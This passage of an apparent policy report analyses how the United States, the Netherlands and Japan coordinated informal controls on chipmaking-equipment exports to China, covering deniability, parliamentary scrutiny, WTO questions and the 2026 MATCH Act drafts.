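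Suppose L is 10, S is 3 and R is 8. If q is 0.5, complying costs 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, so the ally complies only if it thinks the chance of American action is above 0.70. If q falls to 0.2, complying costs 4.6, and the ally complies if it thinks that chance is above 0.46. The table shows two other changes, with L still at 10.

| Situation | S | q | R | Chance of US action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
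| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | above 0.70 |
| China is less likely to retaliate | 3 | 0.2 | 8 | above 0.46 |
| Retaliation would do half the harm | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | above 0.50 |
| The ally has more sales to lose | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | above 0.90 |

The allies hoped that secrecy would lower q, as in the second row, but little evidence shows that it did. American help with critical minerals in 2024, when Toyota feared losing supplies, would have affected R instead. The last row resembles what happened as ASML and Tokyo Electron came to earn more in China. Washington needed a more credible threat in 2024 partly because the earlier controls had left the allied companies with so much business there.

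The inequality also implies that two allies may refuse together when each would comply alone. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the United States would act against a lone holdout, but a 0.5 probability that it would act against two allies together. At the starting point, an ally on its own faces an expected loss of 8 if it refuses and 7 if it complies, so it complies. If two allies can count on each other to refuse, each faces an expected loss of 5 from refusing, so both refuse.

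The model's most important omission is that an ally may want the restriction for its own security. Under the starting assumptions, if an ally values keeping advanced machines out of China at 3, for example, the chance of American action needed to make it restrict exports falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If it values this at more than 7, it will restrict them without any threat.

The inequality also treats compliance as a yes-or-no choice, but the Dutch could partly comply by choosing an overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres. It assumes that an ally that complies is safe from American action, which the MATCH Act has put in doubt. It also treats L and p as independent, but a very damaging threat may be less believable. American chipmakers need ASML's machines too, so crippling the company would hurt the United States' own industry.

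### Were there too few suppliers to need a forum?

A simpler explanation for the informal channel than American pressure is the small number of suppliers. If nearly all advanced lithography comes from two allied countries, the United States needs only two agreements, and a forum would add meetings without adding control. The US Semiconductor Industry Association made a related point before the controls existed, telling the US government that agreement among the chip-producing countries would not be enough to change the Wassenaar list (SIA 2022). Most of the other members had no relevant industry, so including them added little except the risk of a veto.

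This explains well why lithography did not need a large forum in 2023, but it is less convincing for chipmaking equipment as a whole. By 2024 American officials were worried about exports from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and counted South Korea among the allies with important equipment makers. BIS had to list 33 countries whose exports it would exempt. With that many governments involved, a regular meeting would have saved some work, but Washington instead wrote a rule for everyone and decided by itself who was exempt.

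The small number of suppliers also increased American leverage. Because only ASML and Nikon made immersion machines, and Japan had already listed Nikon's, BIS could put pressure on the Netherlands with one technical entry. With twenty suppliers in ten countries, the same entry would have affected many governments and given them a reason to object together. The two explanations therefore overlap, because having few suppliers made a forum less necessary and also made it easier for Washington to do without one.

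### Did the allies act from conviction?

The allies may also have agreed to the controls because they shared the American view of China. By 2020 the Dutch cabinet had its own framework for judging chip exports, and Japan listed some deposition machines before the United States did. These steps suggest that neither government was doing only the minimum needed to avoid American punishment.

The timing also counts against coercion as the sole explanation. The zero threshold, the July 2024 threat and the December rules all came after the January 2023 understanding. The Dutch and Japanese knew from the 2020 Huawei case that Washington could extend its law to foreign factories, and this may have influenced them. But officials had not yet written the rules that would have made the threat concrete. The Dutch had also already been refusing EUV licences since 2019.

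SIA wrote in 2022 that many foreign partners did not share American concerns about particular countries. The allies' later behaviour suggests they shared those concerns up to a point. They restricted machines that were mainly useful for advanced chips, but they were much slower to stop servicing, and in 2023 they did not copy the American controls on ordinary equipment for advanced factories. One commenter on the US rules had told BIS that allies were very unlikely ever to restrict the more basic machines. BIS replied only that it gave priority to working with other governments.

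The allies' own conviction therefore explains much of the original understanding, and American pressure explains more of what followed. The clearest case is the 1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch left off their own list and added only after Washington had claimed jurisdiction over them. Even then, the allies did less than the Americans wanted. Kessler told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling", and threatened to act alone if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not fall in line. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025), which reports his remarks, notes that the Dutch had by then tightened their rules several times.

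## Deniability and its cost in accountability

An allied minister who refuses an export licence at Washington's request can usually explain the refusal truthfully without mentioning Washington. The minister can say that the government made a national decision and that officials judged the application on its merits, under rules that apply to every destination. This deniability can last even after the arrangement is no longer secret. Beijing knew about the January 2023 understanding almost at once, but neither ally ever had to admit that it was holding back a particular machine because the Americans had asked.

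Export licensing makes deniability easier. Officials deal with one company about one sale, keep the file confidential and need not announce the result. They can also let a licence expire. A committee that discussed particular sales would make denials harder to believe, because everyone would know who had taken part. The Wassenaar Arrangement is less of a problem because it leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned.

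### The EUV licence of 2018

By 2018 the Dutch government had given ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a customer in China. ASML has never named the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) is the fullest account of what followed, and is based mostly on unnamed sources familiar with the American effort.

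US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content exceeded the de minimis rule's 25 per cent threshold. It did not, according to one of the reporters' sources. Commerce began to consider a lower threshold for some cases, but meanwhile the United States had no legal power to block the sale and could only ask the Dutch to do so.

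American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Defense Department officials also met their Dutch counterparts several times to explain the security risks. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, visited the Netherlands and urged Rutte to block the sale. In public he asked only that allies do nothing to endanger "our shared security interest", without mentioning chip equipment.

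Rutte went to the White House on 18 July. Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials during the visit, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology.

By then the licence had expired, unused, on 30 June. The intelligence report therefore cannot be why ASML did not ship the machine while it still had permission, though it may have influenced the decision on renewal. ASML had applied for a new licence in June, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020). Officials would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, but the foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in that time. Alper and colleagues write that the government decided against renewal shortly after the White House visit, while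 ASML said in January 2020 that it was still waiting for an answer. Both accounts may be right, because the government could block the shipment by leaving the application unanswered.

No minister announced a ban. Nikkei reported the delay in November 2019, and the American campaign became public only in January 2020, almost six months after Rutte's visit. Rutte's spokeswoman said the government could not discuss individual licences, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said it had sovereign discretion over them. China had been lobbying for the machine, according to WorldECR, so these answers also spared the Dutch from telling Beijing that the American campaign had succeeded.

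The Dutch Financial Times reported that nearly every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands alone should decide who gets a licence. Arne Weverling, an MP from Rutte's party, said the minister did not need ambassadors for that. After such statements, a minister could hardly have told MPs that a foreign government had decisively influenced the decision.

The United States very likely influenced the Dutch decision. The Dutch had approved the sale before the American campaign began, and they let the approval lapse during it. But they may have sincerely changed their minds, since an intelligence report can persuade a government as well as pressure it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the government would have given the same answer either way.

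### The licence revoked in late 2023

From 1 September 2023 ASML needed Dutch licences to export its newer immersion machines. On 1 January 2024 it announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for 2023 shipments of two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The revocation affected a small number of customers in China. It probably stopped only a few machines, since Chinese buyers had already heard that they should not expect licences for these models from the start of 2024 (Reuters, *ASML shares dip after Netherlands pulls licence for some China exports*, 2024).

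*US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, reports that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called the Dutch government about the shipments late in 2023, and that Dutch officials asked the Americans to contact ASML directly. If ASML had held the machines back voluntarily, the Dutch government would have had no decision to explain. The government eventually revoked part of the licence.

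The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that it reviews licence applications case by case, on national security grounds. China responded mildly, with a foreign ministry spokesman calling on the Netherlands to protect the two countries' common interests and keep supply chains stable.

The public learned of the revocation from ASML, whose investors needed to know about anything that might affect its sales. China had accounted for 46 per cent of those sales in the third quarter of 2023, so the government could not keep the revocation secret, though it could conceal its reasons.

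Zeedijk, a Dutch MP from the New Social Contract party, asked in written parliamentary questions whether the Americans had requested the revocation and whether they had promised anything in return (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2024). The trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, replied that the Netherlands was in regular contact with partners in Europe, the United States and Asia, and that the cabinet did not disclose what they discussed. He would not confirm the revocation either, although ASML had announced it five weeks earlier. He said only that a review of the risks could lead officials to allow an export, refuse it or reconsider an earlier decision.

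Van Leeuwen gave some evidence that officials were really deciding case by case. He said the government had granted a few licences to export advanced equipment to China since September, which it presumably would not have done under a disguised ban. However, the licence it partly revoked may have been one of them.

### What "country-neutral" means

Van Leeuwen also called the Dutch regulation country-neutral, as his predecessor Liesje Schreinemacher had done. She used the term in April 2023, when an MP named Eppink asked why her March letter on the new controls had not mentioned China. In the same answer, she listed the country of destination among the things officials consider when deciding on a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023). So although the licence requirement is neutral, officials can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same machine for China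 without departing from the published rule.

Diplomacy was only part of the reason the Dutch and Japanese rules did not name their target. CSIS's study of allied legal powers found that US allies generally lack controls that apply to a whole country as American ones do. The Dutch and Japanese used the kind of rule they already had. It was also less provocative, but because they already had it, their use of it is weak evidence that they were trying to hide their target.

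Eppink also asked whether case-by-case decisions would subject every licence to international bargaining. Schreinemacher said no, because officials would judge each application nationally and on its own merits. Nine months later, a report emerged that Sullivan had called the Dutch government about particular shipments. The call suggests that foreign governments took part in discussions about individual exports, though it does not prove that Sullivan decided the outcome.

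### What Dutch MPs asked and what they learned

Members of the Dutch parliament asked about American requests again and again. The table gives some of their questions and the replies.

| Date of reply | Question | Minister's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2022 | Did a US official ask in June for a ban on DUV exports? | The conversation was confidential |
| 20 December 2022 | Has the cabinet agreed to restrictions, and if so why has it not told parliament? | Talks with partners are confidential, and no policy change is at hand |
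| 11 April 2023 | What guarantee is there that Japan will join in? | Japan decides its own policy |
| 5 February 2024 | Did the US ask for the licence to be revoked? | The cabinet does not disclose such talks |

The question answered in November 2022 came from Laurens Dassen, leader of Volt, a small pro-European party (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2022). Dassen wanted to know whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to extend the "existing export ban" on EUV to DUV. By then MPs were treating the EUV restriction as a ban, though no minister had declared one. Schreinemacher acknowledged that the subject involved economic as well as security interests, and cited its sensitivity as a reason for saying no more.

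The December questions came closest to the understanding. On 12 December the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Three days later, two MPs from the liberal party D66, Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma, asked whether this was true. The ministers replied within five days, according to the Tweede Kamer record, and promised to inform parliament if policy changed. The three governments reached their understanding 38 days after the reply.

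The reply may have been accurate when the ministers gave it, since the talks were still going on and Rutte had yet to visit Washington. But the ministers defined their duty to inform as a duty to report changes of policy, and a promise to another government is not yet a change of policy. MPs first heard of new controls from Schreinemacher on 8 March 2023, forty days after the understanding. They could then debate the planned regulation, but the Netherlands had already made its promises to the United States and Japan.

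The exchange about Japan shows that MPs had no means of judging whether the Netherlands had made a good bargain. Boutkan, also of Volt, worried that Japan might accept restrictions on Dutch companies and avoid those that hurt its own. CSIS's sources said that both allies had promised the United States not to backfill. That would have partly answered the concern, but Schreinemacher did not acknowledge such a promise and so could not cite it. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she pointed instead to the list of equipment that Japan had published on 31 March and said that Japan made its own decisions. Asked whether the Netherlands would withdraw its controls if Japan's turned out to be light, she said no. That may have been a sincere commitment to national security or the only answer open to her.

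MPs did receive some information in private, through the confidential annex and briefings of December 2022 and another briefing from officials on 8 March 2023. What the officials told them about the promises, if anything, is not public. Closed briefings also allow only limited scrutiny, because an MP who learns something there cannot use it in open debate or explain it to voters.

Questions continued under later governments. In the autumn of 2024 an MP asked what role the United States had played in new limits on ASML's exports, and the government's answers again described the limits as country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, 2024). ASML's own statement had cited the American regulation behind them.

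By 2026 Sjoerdsma, one of the two D66 members who had asked about an agreement in December 2022, was trade minister and had to answer such questions himself. That July he replied to a member's questions about American claims that EUV technology had reached China, in *Antwoorden van de minister van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). The government also published the internal note behind his answers, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), with the officials' names blacked out. Parliament can therefore see how officials prepare an answer, but still not what allies have said to each other.

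Legislators can ask more specific questions when they have a published text. In 2022, Dutch MPs could ask little more than whether an agreement existed. When MPs asked about the MATCH Act in 2026, they could refer to a particular provision. A Tweede Kamer document records that one MP asked whether a ban on servicing would expose ASML and its Dutch suppliers to claims for breach of contract.

### The Commission's case against going alone

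The European Commission made a different complaint in its January 2024 *White Paper on Export Controls*, which discusses the Dutch list alongside those of Spain and Lithuania. EU law did not require a government to tell the Commission or other member states about a national control before adopting it. Yet such a control could disrupt supply chains in neighbouring countries, and a foreign government might retaliate against several member states or the whole Union.

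If China challenged the Dutch regulation at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Commission would also have to defend it on the Netherlands' behalf, because the EU conducts trade disputes for all its members. It might have to argue for a rule that it had not helped to write and that rested partly on a foreign request it knew little about.

The Commission argued that the lack of a common position also weakened governments in negotiations. Allies could press a member state to adopt controls based on their own view of security, while the country that stood to lose the goods threatened it with retaliation. This description fits the Dutch case well, though the Commission named neither the United States nor ASML. Dassen had made a similar point in 2022, when he asked whether the Netherlands would bargain better through Europe. Schreinemacher answered that export control was a national power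 and that the Commission had no authority to act.

The Commission worried more about a patchwork of rules that nobody could see in full than about a single secret promise. It published the first compilation of national lists in October 2023. Most member states were applying one another's listed controls, or planned to, by notifying companies individually and privately. A company might therefore not know which controls applied in a neighbouring country, and the government that wrote the original list might not know who had copied it.

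Deniability also made a European solution harder. The Commission wanted to add controls that Russia had blocked to the common EU list. It thought it could do this quickly through its own regulation if member states confirmed that they had made international commitments on the items. The Netherlands could not easily do so because it would not acknowledge its commitment. An understanding between one member state and two outside countries might not have qualified anyway, but because this one was unpublished, it could not even be tried.

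The Commission had its own reasons to favour a larger role for Brussels. It also wrote about what the law required, and the Dutch had done more than that. In her March letter, the Dutch trade minister said the Netherlands had been in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states to explain the planned controls and win support. This weakens the charge that the Dutch surprised their partners, but it doesn't show that partners could influence the outcome, since the cabinet had already chosen the technologies by March.

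The Commission proposed a forum where senior officials could discuss export controls, and earlier notice of national control lists. Its April 2025 recommendation asked governments to share draft lists with one another and invite comments before adopting them (EU Reporter, *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls*). Each step is voluntary (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists*). The recommendation covers national lists, so a government that lets a licence expire, as the Dutch did in 2019, has no draft to share.

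### Whether Congress had a right to the text

The Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress its international agreements since 1972. If publishing an agreement would harm national security, the executive could send it only to the two foreign affairs committees, under an injunction of secrecy. But State Department regulations exempted non-binding commitments and arrangements that lacked "precision and specificity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. The January 2023 understanding was probably exempt because it was non-binding, and perhaps also because its details were still unsettled.

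Congress voted to close this gap in December 2022, when it amended the act about five weeks before the three governments reached their understanding. A committee report in the Congressional Record's *Report on section 5947, Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) supported diplomacy through non-binding instruments, but only with accountability to Congress and as much openness to the public as was appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that there was "increasingly less visibility" into American commitments as these instruments multiplied.

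Under the amended law, a non-binding instrument "qualifies" if it involves a foreign government or other foreign body and meets one of two further conditions. Either it is likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or a senior member of the relevant committees has asked about it in writing. The secretary of state must send congressional leaders and committees a list of qualifying instruments and their texts at least once a month, under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*.

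The January understanding, which led two allies to restrict a major industry's exports to China, would seem to meet that test easily, but it came too early to be listed. The amendment took effect only in September 2023, and the U.S. Department of State's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), which implemented it, appeared on 2 October. The monthly list covers instruments that governments finalised in the previous month.

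Later arrangements are a harder case. If American officials reached a new understanding with The Hague or Tokyo in 2024, for example on servicing, the law might have required them to report it. Nothing public indicates that they reported one. They could argue that they only held talks and that each ally then acted on its own. A law about instruments is harder to apply to an oral agreement, because officials may have no document to hand over. The committees could still ask in writing, but they would need to know what to ask about.

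The administration may have briefed members of Congress privately about the January understanding, but it would have done so as a courtesy rather than under the duty Congress had just created.

### China's question at the World Trade Organization

China publicly pressed the United States, Japan and the Netherlands about their reported agreement at a meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023. "Does the agreement exist?" China's delegate asked, according to Ip's report in the South China Morning Post. The delegate also asked whether, if it did, the three countries should notify it to the WTO so that other members could review it.

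Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, gives the fullest account of the meeting, based on people familiar with it. China said there was reason to believe the agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had come about under American pressure, and that it went against the WTO's principles of openness and transparency. According to Feng (2023), in *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export*, the Chinese delegate also suggested that the three governments were keeping the contents secret because they may have known that the deal broke the rules.

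None of the replies settled whether there was an agreement:

- The United States said that the council was not the right place to discuss national security, including export controls.
- Japan said that its controls rested on its own foreign trade law and were consistent with WTO agreements.
- The EU, speaking for the Netherlands, said that the Dutch were preparing a national measure, which EU rules on dual-use goods allowed.

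The EU's reply is an early example of the problem that the Commission described nine months later. The EU's representative had to answer a question about an understanding that the EU had not joined, and talked about the Dutch regulation instead. Agence Europe's *Beijing complains about Dutch export controls on semiconductors* (2023) reports that the representative also said the Dutch procedure was still under way. That was true of the regulation, but the understanding was already more than two months old.

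China's legal case for disclosure had weaknesses. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, requires members to publish agreements between governments that affect trade policy, but only those in force, and a non-binding understanding might not count. The treaty also lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. At the same meeting, China objected that the United States used the security exception too freely and regarded its use as beyond review by WTO panels. The three governments could publish their rules, as they later did, and still decline to notify the WTO of the understanding.

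Beijing's interest in transparency was selective too. It wanted other WTO members to scrutinise an agreement aimed at Chinese industry, but three months later it announced its own licence requirement for gallium and germanium. Still, it was reasonable to ask whether the three governments had coordinated their restrictions or arrived at them separately, and other members with companies in the supply chain also had an interest in the answer.

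### Confidential licences and undisclosed promises

Some of the criticism is unfair to the governments. Most countries keep licensing decisions confidential because applications contain prices, customers' names and technical details, and officials may rely on intelligence to assess them. The United States also keeps information from licence applications confidential. The Netherlands balances this by regularly publishing overall figures on dual-use exports (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025). The ministry's licence database allowed reporters to establish that the EUV licence had expired without a replacement.

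Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason for silence about the late 2023 revocation. Once ASML had announced it and named the machines, the government had few business secrets left to protect. A minister could have said whether an ally had asked for the revocation and still kept prices and customers confidential.

Both allies published their rules before enforcing them, so the objection that they made secret law is wrong. The Dutch government gave companies two months to adapt, and the Dutch parliament could have debated the rule and pressed the minister to change it. Schreinemacher told Eppink that the rule had no end date but a minister could always withdraw it if it was no longer needed.

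Ministers also answered MPs' questions, sometimes within days, which deserves some credit. Cabinets routinely keep ongoing negotiations private because a government that reveals its position loses bargaining power. This is a good defence of the replies from November and December 2022. It is less convincing for April 2023 and February 2024, when the understanding was complete and its main results were public. By then, silence mainly helped each government maintain that it had acted by itself.

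The remaining objection is that the governments have still not published the terms of their promises. A parliament needs to know those terms to judge whether a minister is using national discretion or carrying out an agreement.

Ministers could have disclosed the terms to MPs in confidence without giving up deniability towards China. The Dutch cabinet had already given MPs a confidential annex to read in December 2022, and the American committees had long been able to receive agreements under an injunction of secrecy. The cabinet may have used the briefing of 8 March 2023 to tell MPs what it had promised, which would have given them at least a chance to object in private. Otherwise, it withheld the terms from MPs it had trusted with a confidential document three months earlier.

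## How well the understandings have lasted

The three leaders behind the January 2023 understanding left office within seven months of one another: Mark Rutte in July 2024, Fumio Kishida in October 2024 and Joe Biden in January 2025. Their successors took over promises that had no published text and no committee to interpret them.

Such an arrangement can break down if an ally repeals its rules, or if it keeps them but stops updating them while China's chipmakers find new uses for machines that need no licence. It can also break down if the governments come to disagree about what they had promised.

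### The rules are still in force

Both allies have kept their controls and revised them. Japan adjusted the thresholds of seven items in July 2024. The Dutch extended their licence requirement to two more ASML models that September, added certain measuring and inspection machines from April 2025, and amended their regulation again in November 2025 to fit the new EU list. The cabinet that replaced Rutte's made both additions, so the policy evidently did not depend on the people who started it.

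A regulation can stay in force while officials apply it more leniently, and the Dutch and Japanese governments do not publish how they decide on licences for China. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports an April 2026 letter to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee. Moolenaar wrote that ASML planned to start shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn. The machines might have been outside the Dutch control list, or Dutch officials might have been willing to license them. Only the second would raise the question of whether the Dutch were keeping their word, and an outsider could not answer it without knowing what they had promised.

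### Where allied and American controls still differ

Most of the differences that Americans complain about in 2026 date from 2022 and 2023.

| Difference | In 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres | The US claimed control; the Dutch did not | Dutch licence requirement since September 2024 |
| Less accurate immersion machines | Outside both the Dutch and the American lithography entries | Members of Congress want all three governments to stop sales |
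| Servicing machines in advanced factories | US companies could not do it without a licence; the allies had no separate rule | Still in dispute |
| Ordinary equipment for advanced factories | The US controlled it by customer; the allies controlled only listed machines | Still in dispute |

The Dutch closed the overlay gap eleven months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) highlighted it by issuing its own rule. Rules on servicing have been much harder to settle. An ASML engineer may not need a Dutch licence to recalibrate a machine in a Chinese factory if the work involves supplying no listed parts, software or technology, but an Applied Materials engineer would need a US licence to do similar work in an advanced factory.

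The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, in which the American advocacy group endorses the MATCH Act, argues that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service equipment in China because their governments have no matching restrictions. This claim is too strong, since both governments have required licences for a long list of machines since 2023, but it is fair for servicing and for equipment that they never listed.

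The servicing gap is unlikely to be an oversight. In 2024, American officials asked both governments to close it. But companies earn money from servicing machines they have already sold, and a company that breaks a maintenance contract may owe its customer damages. Allies that had accepted a limit on future sales therefore had reason to treat a limit on servicing as a new request.

### What China has gone on buying

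China's imports of chipmaking machinery grew by about 19 per cent a year, from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025. The figures come from the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, as cited in a news report reproduced by the blog intuitivefred888 (2026).

The $51 billion import total cannot show that an ally broke a promise, because it includes machines from every supplying country and machines for older chips, which the governments meant to leave alone. Some of the buying was probably stockpiling by factories that expected tighter rules, and Chinese chipmakers that could not buy the best machines may have bought more of the next best. The figures do show that the controls have not cut Chinese chipmaking off from foreign equipment in general. They also help explain the politics, because Congress sees the imports as evidence that the controls leak, while the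 Dutch and Japanese see a market their companies would lose under tighter controls.

### Who was left to keep the talks going

The American government lost much of its first-hand knowledge of the bargain. Jake Sullivan, who led the January 2023 talks, and Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, left with President Biden. Matthew Borman, a career official who had worked with foreign governments on export controls for many years, left BIS in 2025. Political appointees leave after any change of president, but when an agreement is unwritten, their successors have to reconstruct it from internal notes and what the other governments tell them.

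BIS has also not revised its equipment controls in any comparable way since December 2024, and the allies had mostly acted in response to specific American steps. The Dutch listed the two ASML models after BIS had claimed jurisdiction over them, and announced the measuring and inspection controls about six weeks after the December 2024 rules. Since then the allies have had no new American list to match. The United States was meanwhile negotiating with Beijing, and in November 2025 it agreed to delay its rule on companies owned by listed firms, so an ally could reasonably ask why it should go further than Washington.

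Washington still had some interest. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler threatened to act alone, but he did not publish a list of what the allies would have to do to satisfy him.

### A deadline in place of persuasion

Members of Congress wrote such a list themselves. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Its stated aim is to close "critical gaps" in the controls (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that China cannot make advanced chips without these machines and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

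The text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Its timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law:

- **Day 1:** The Commerce and State departments start talks with every "allied supplier country", which means any country that makes the equipment in question and is not on a short list of adversaries.
- **Day 60:** They send Congress a list of the equipment and the factories they want to restrict.
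- **Day 90:** They brief Congress on which countries have not yet adopted the controls and what incentives might persuade them.
- **Day 150:** They either certify that all the supplier countries have aligned or name those that have not.
- **Day 240 at the latest:** The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defence and energy agree.

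To align, a country must refuse licences for the listed equipment to any destination in China, except existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It must also refuse all supplies and servicing to certain factories, including any Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips and every factory of SMIC, Huawei and several other named companies, whatever it makes. SMIC's 28-nanometre plants would no longer be able to buy general-purpose machines, which the October 2022 rules had allowed.

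The bill also covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the difference between the Dutch and American overlay limits would no longer matter.

If a country has not aligned in time, BIS must extend US controls to that country's exports. The bill lets BIS do this by claiming jurisdiction over any machine that contains US content or a chip probably made with American equipment. BIS can also restrict the use of American components, for example by barring a US supplier's parts from an ASML machine bound for China.

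The rule on servicing is even broader. Read literally, it obliges BIS to require a US licence for all servicing in the restricted factories if even one country has not aligned, including servicing by companies from countries that have. If the Netherlands refused and Japan complied, Tokyo Electron might still need a US licence to repair a machine in Shanghai. This would give each ally a reason to press the others to align.

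If an ally aligns its controls later, BIS and the State Department may lift the American controls but are not required to. They must restore them within 60 days of deciding that the ally has materially weakened its own. The act expires after five years, although BIS could probably keep many of the controls under its existing powers.

### How the other versions differ

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Pete Ricketts and three colleagues introduced on 13 April, has the same deadline but leaves more room for diplomacy. It describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable route. It also treats each country separately. Before BIS can extend US controls to a country, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm American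 security. An administration that wanted more time could decline to make those findings, but it would then breach its duty to certify one way or the other.

Baumgartner softened his own bill before the House committee considered it on 22 April. His *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives allies more time and calls for a presumption of denial instead of outright refusal. Allies would have to require licences for servicing but would not have to refuse them. The amendment no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, among the companies whose factories are all off limits. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the amendment also dropped a blanket ban on etching machines that work at very low temperatures.

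| Version | Deadline | Longest extension | Licensing policy for equipment | US controls follow if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Denial | Officials cannot certify that every supplier country has aligned |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | Denial | Officials certify that a country has not aligned, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security |
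| House committee text, April | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Officials cannot certify that every supplier country has aligned |
| Amendment for the defence bill, June | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Officials cannot certify that every supplier country has aligned |

In some respects the committee text is tougher. It mentions removing existing exemptions for allied countries, which would affect the 33 that BIS exempted in December 2024. It would have BIS write directly to the heads of foreign equipment makers about their obligations and the penalties. It also covers an ally weakening its controls "through licensing administration policies or practices", wording aimed at the quiet loosening that nobody could detect from the Dutch or Japanese regulations. Before lifting any control, US officials would have to explain to Congress how they would monitor the ally.

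In June Baumgartner filed another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It has US officials consult allies when they draw up the list of equipment and factories. It also brings back some secrecy, since officials may tell the congressional committees that the allies have complied and the committees must keep this from the public. This option does not cover the list of countries that have failed to comply.

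All four versions of the bill accept licensing policies with "the same practical effect" as the controls they describe. The Netherlands could therefore satisfy the law by privately promising to refuse the licences, without publishing a new rule, even though criticism of informal arrangements motivated the bill.

### Could allies meet the deadline, and would they?

The events of 2023 give a rough test of the bill's timetable. Japan's ordinance took effect 177 days after the January understanding and the Dutch regulation 217 days after it, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. However, the bill's deadlines run from the start of talks rather than from the day governments agree, so the counts under the bill would be longer. Ministers can act much faster when they only have to extend an existing rule, as the Dutch did almost overnight in September 2024.

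A statute that leaves officials little choice would make an ally more willing to comply, because it pushes p, the chance of American action, towards 1 in the earlier inequality, p × L > S + q × R. With the same invented numbers as before, complying would cost an ally with a lot of sales to lose (L = 10, S = 5, R = 8 and q = 0.5) 9. The ally would refuse if it put the chance of American action at 0.8, and comply if that action were certain.

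But a public ultimatum may also raise q, the chance of Chinese retaliation, because the ally would visibly be carrying out an American law aimed at China, and its ministers would struggle to present the decision as national and country-neutral. If q rose to 0.7, the ally's expected loss from complying would be 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 10.6, and it would refuse even if it were certain to be punished for refusing. The sponsors of the confidentiality clause may have had a similar concern.

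A fixed deadline also makes it harder to reward an ally for adopting only some of the controls. In 2023 the United States accepted a Dutch list that was narrower than it wanted, then pressed for the rest. Under the House texts, a country that adopted nearly all the controls but still let its companies service SMIC's machines without a licence would be listed as having failed.

### The Dutch response

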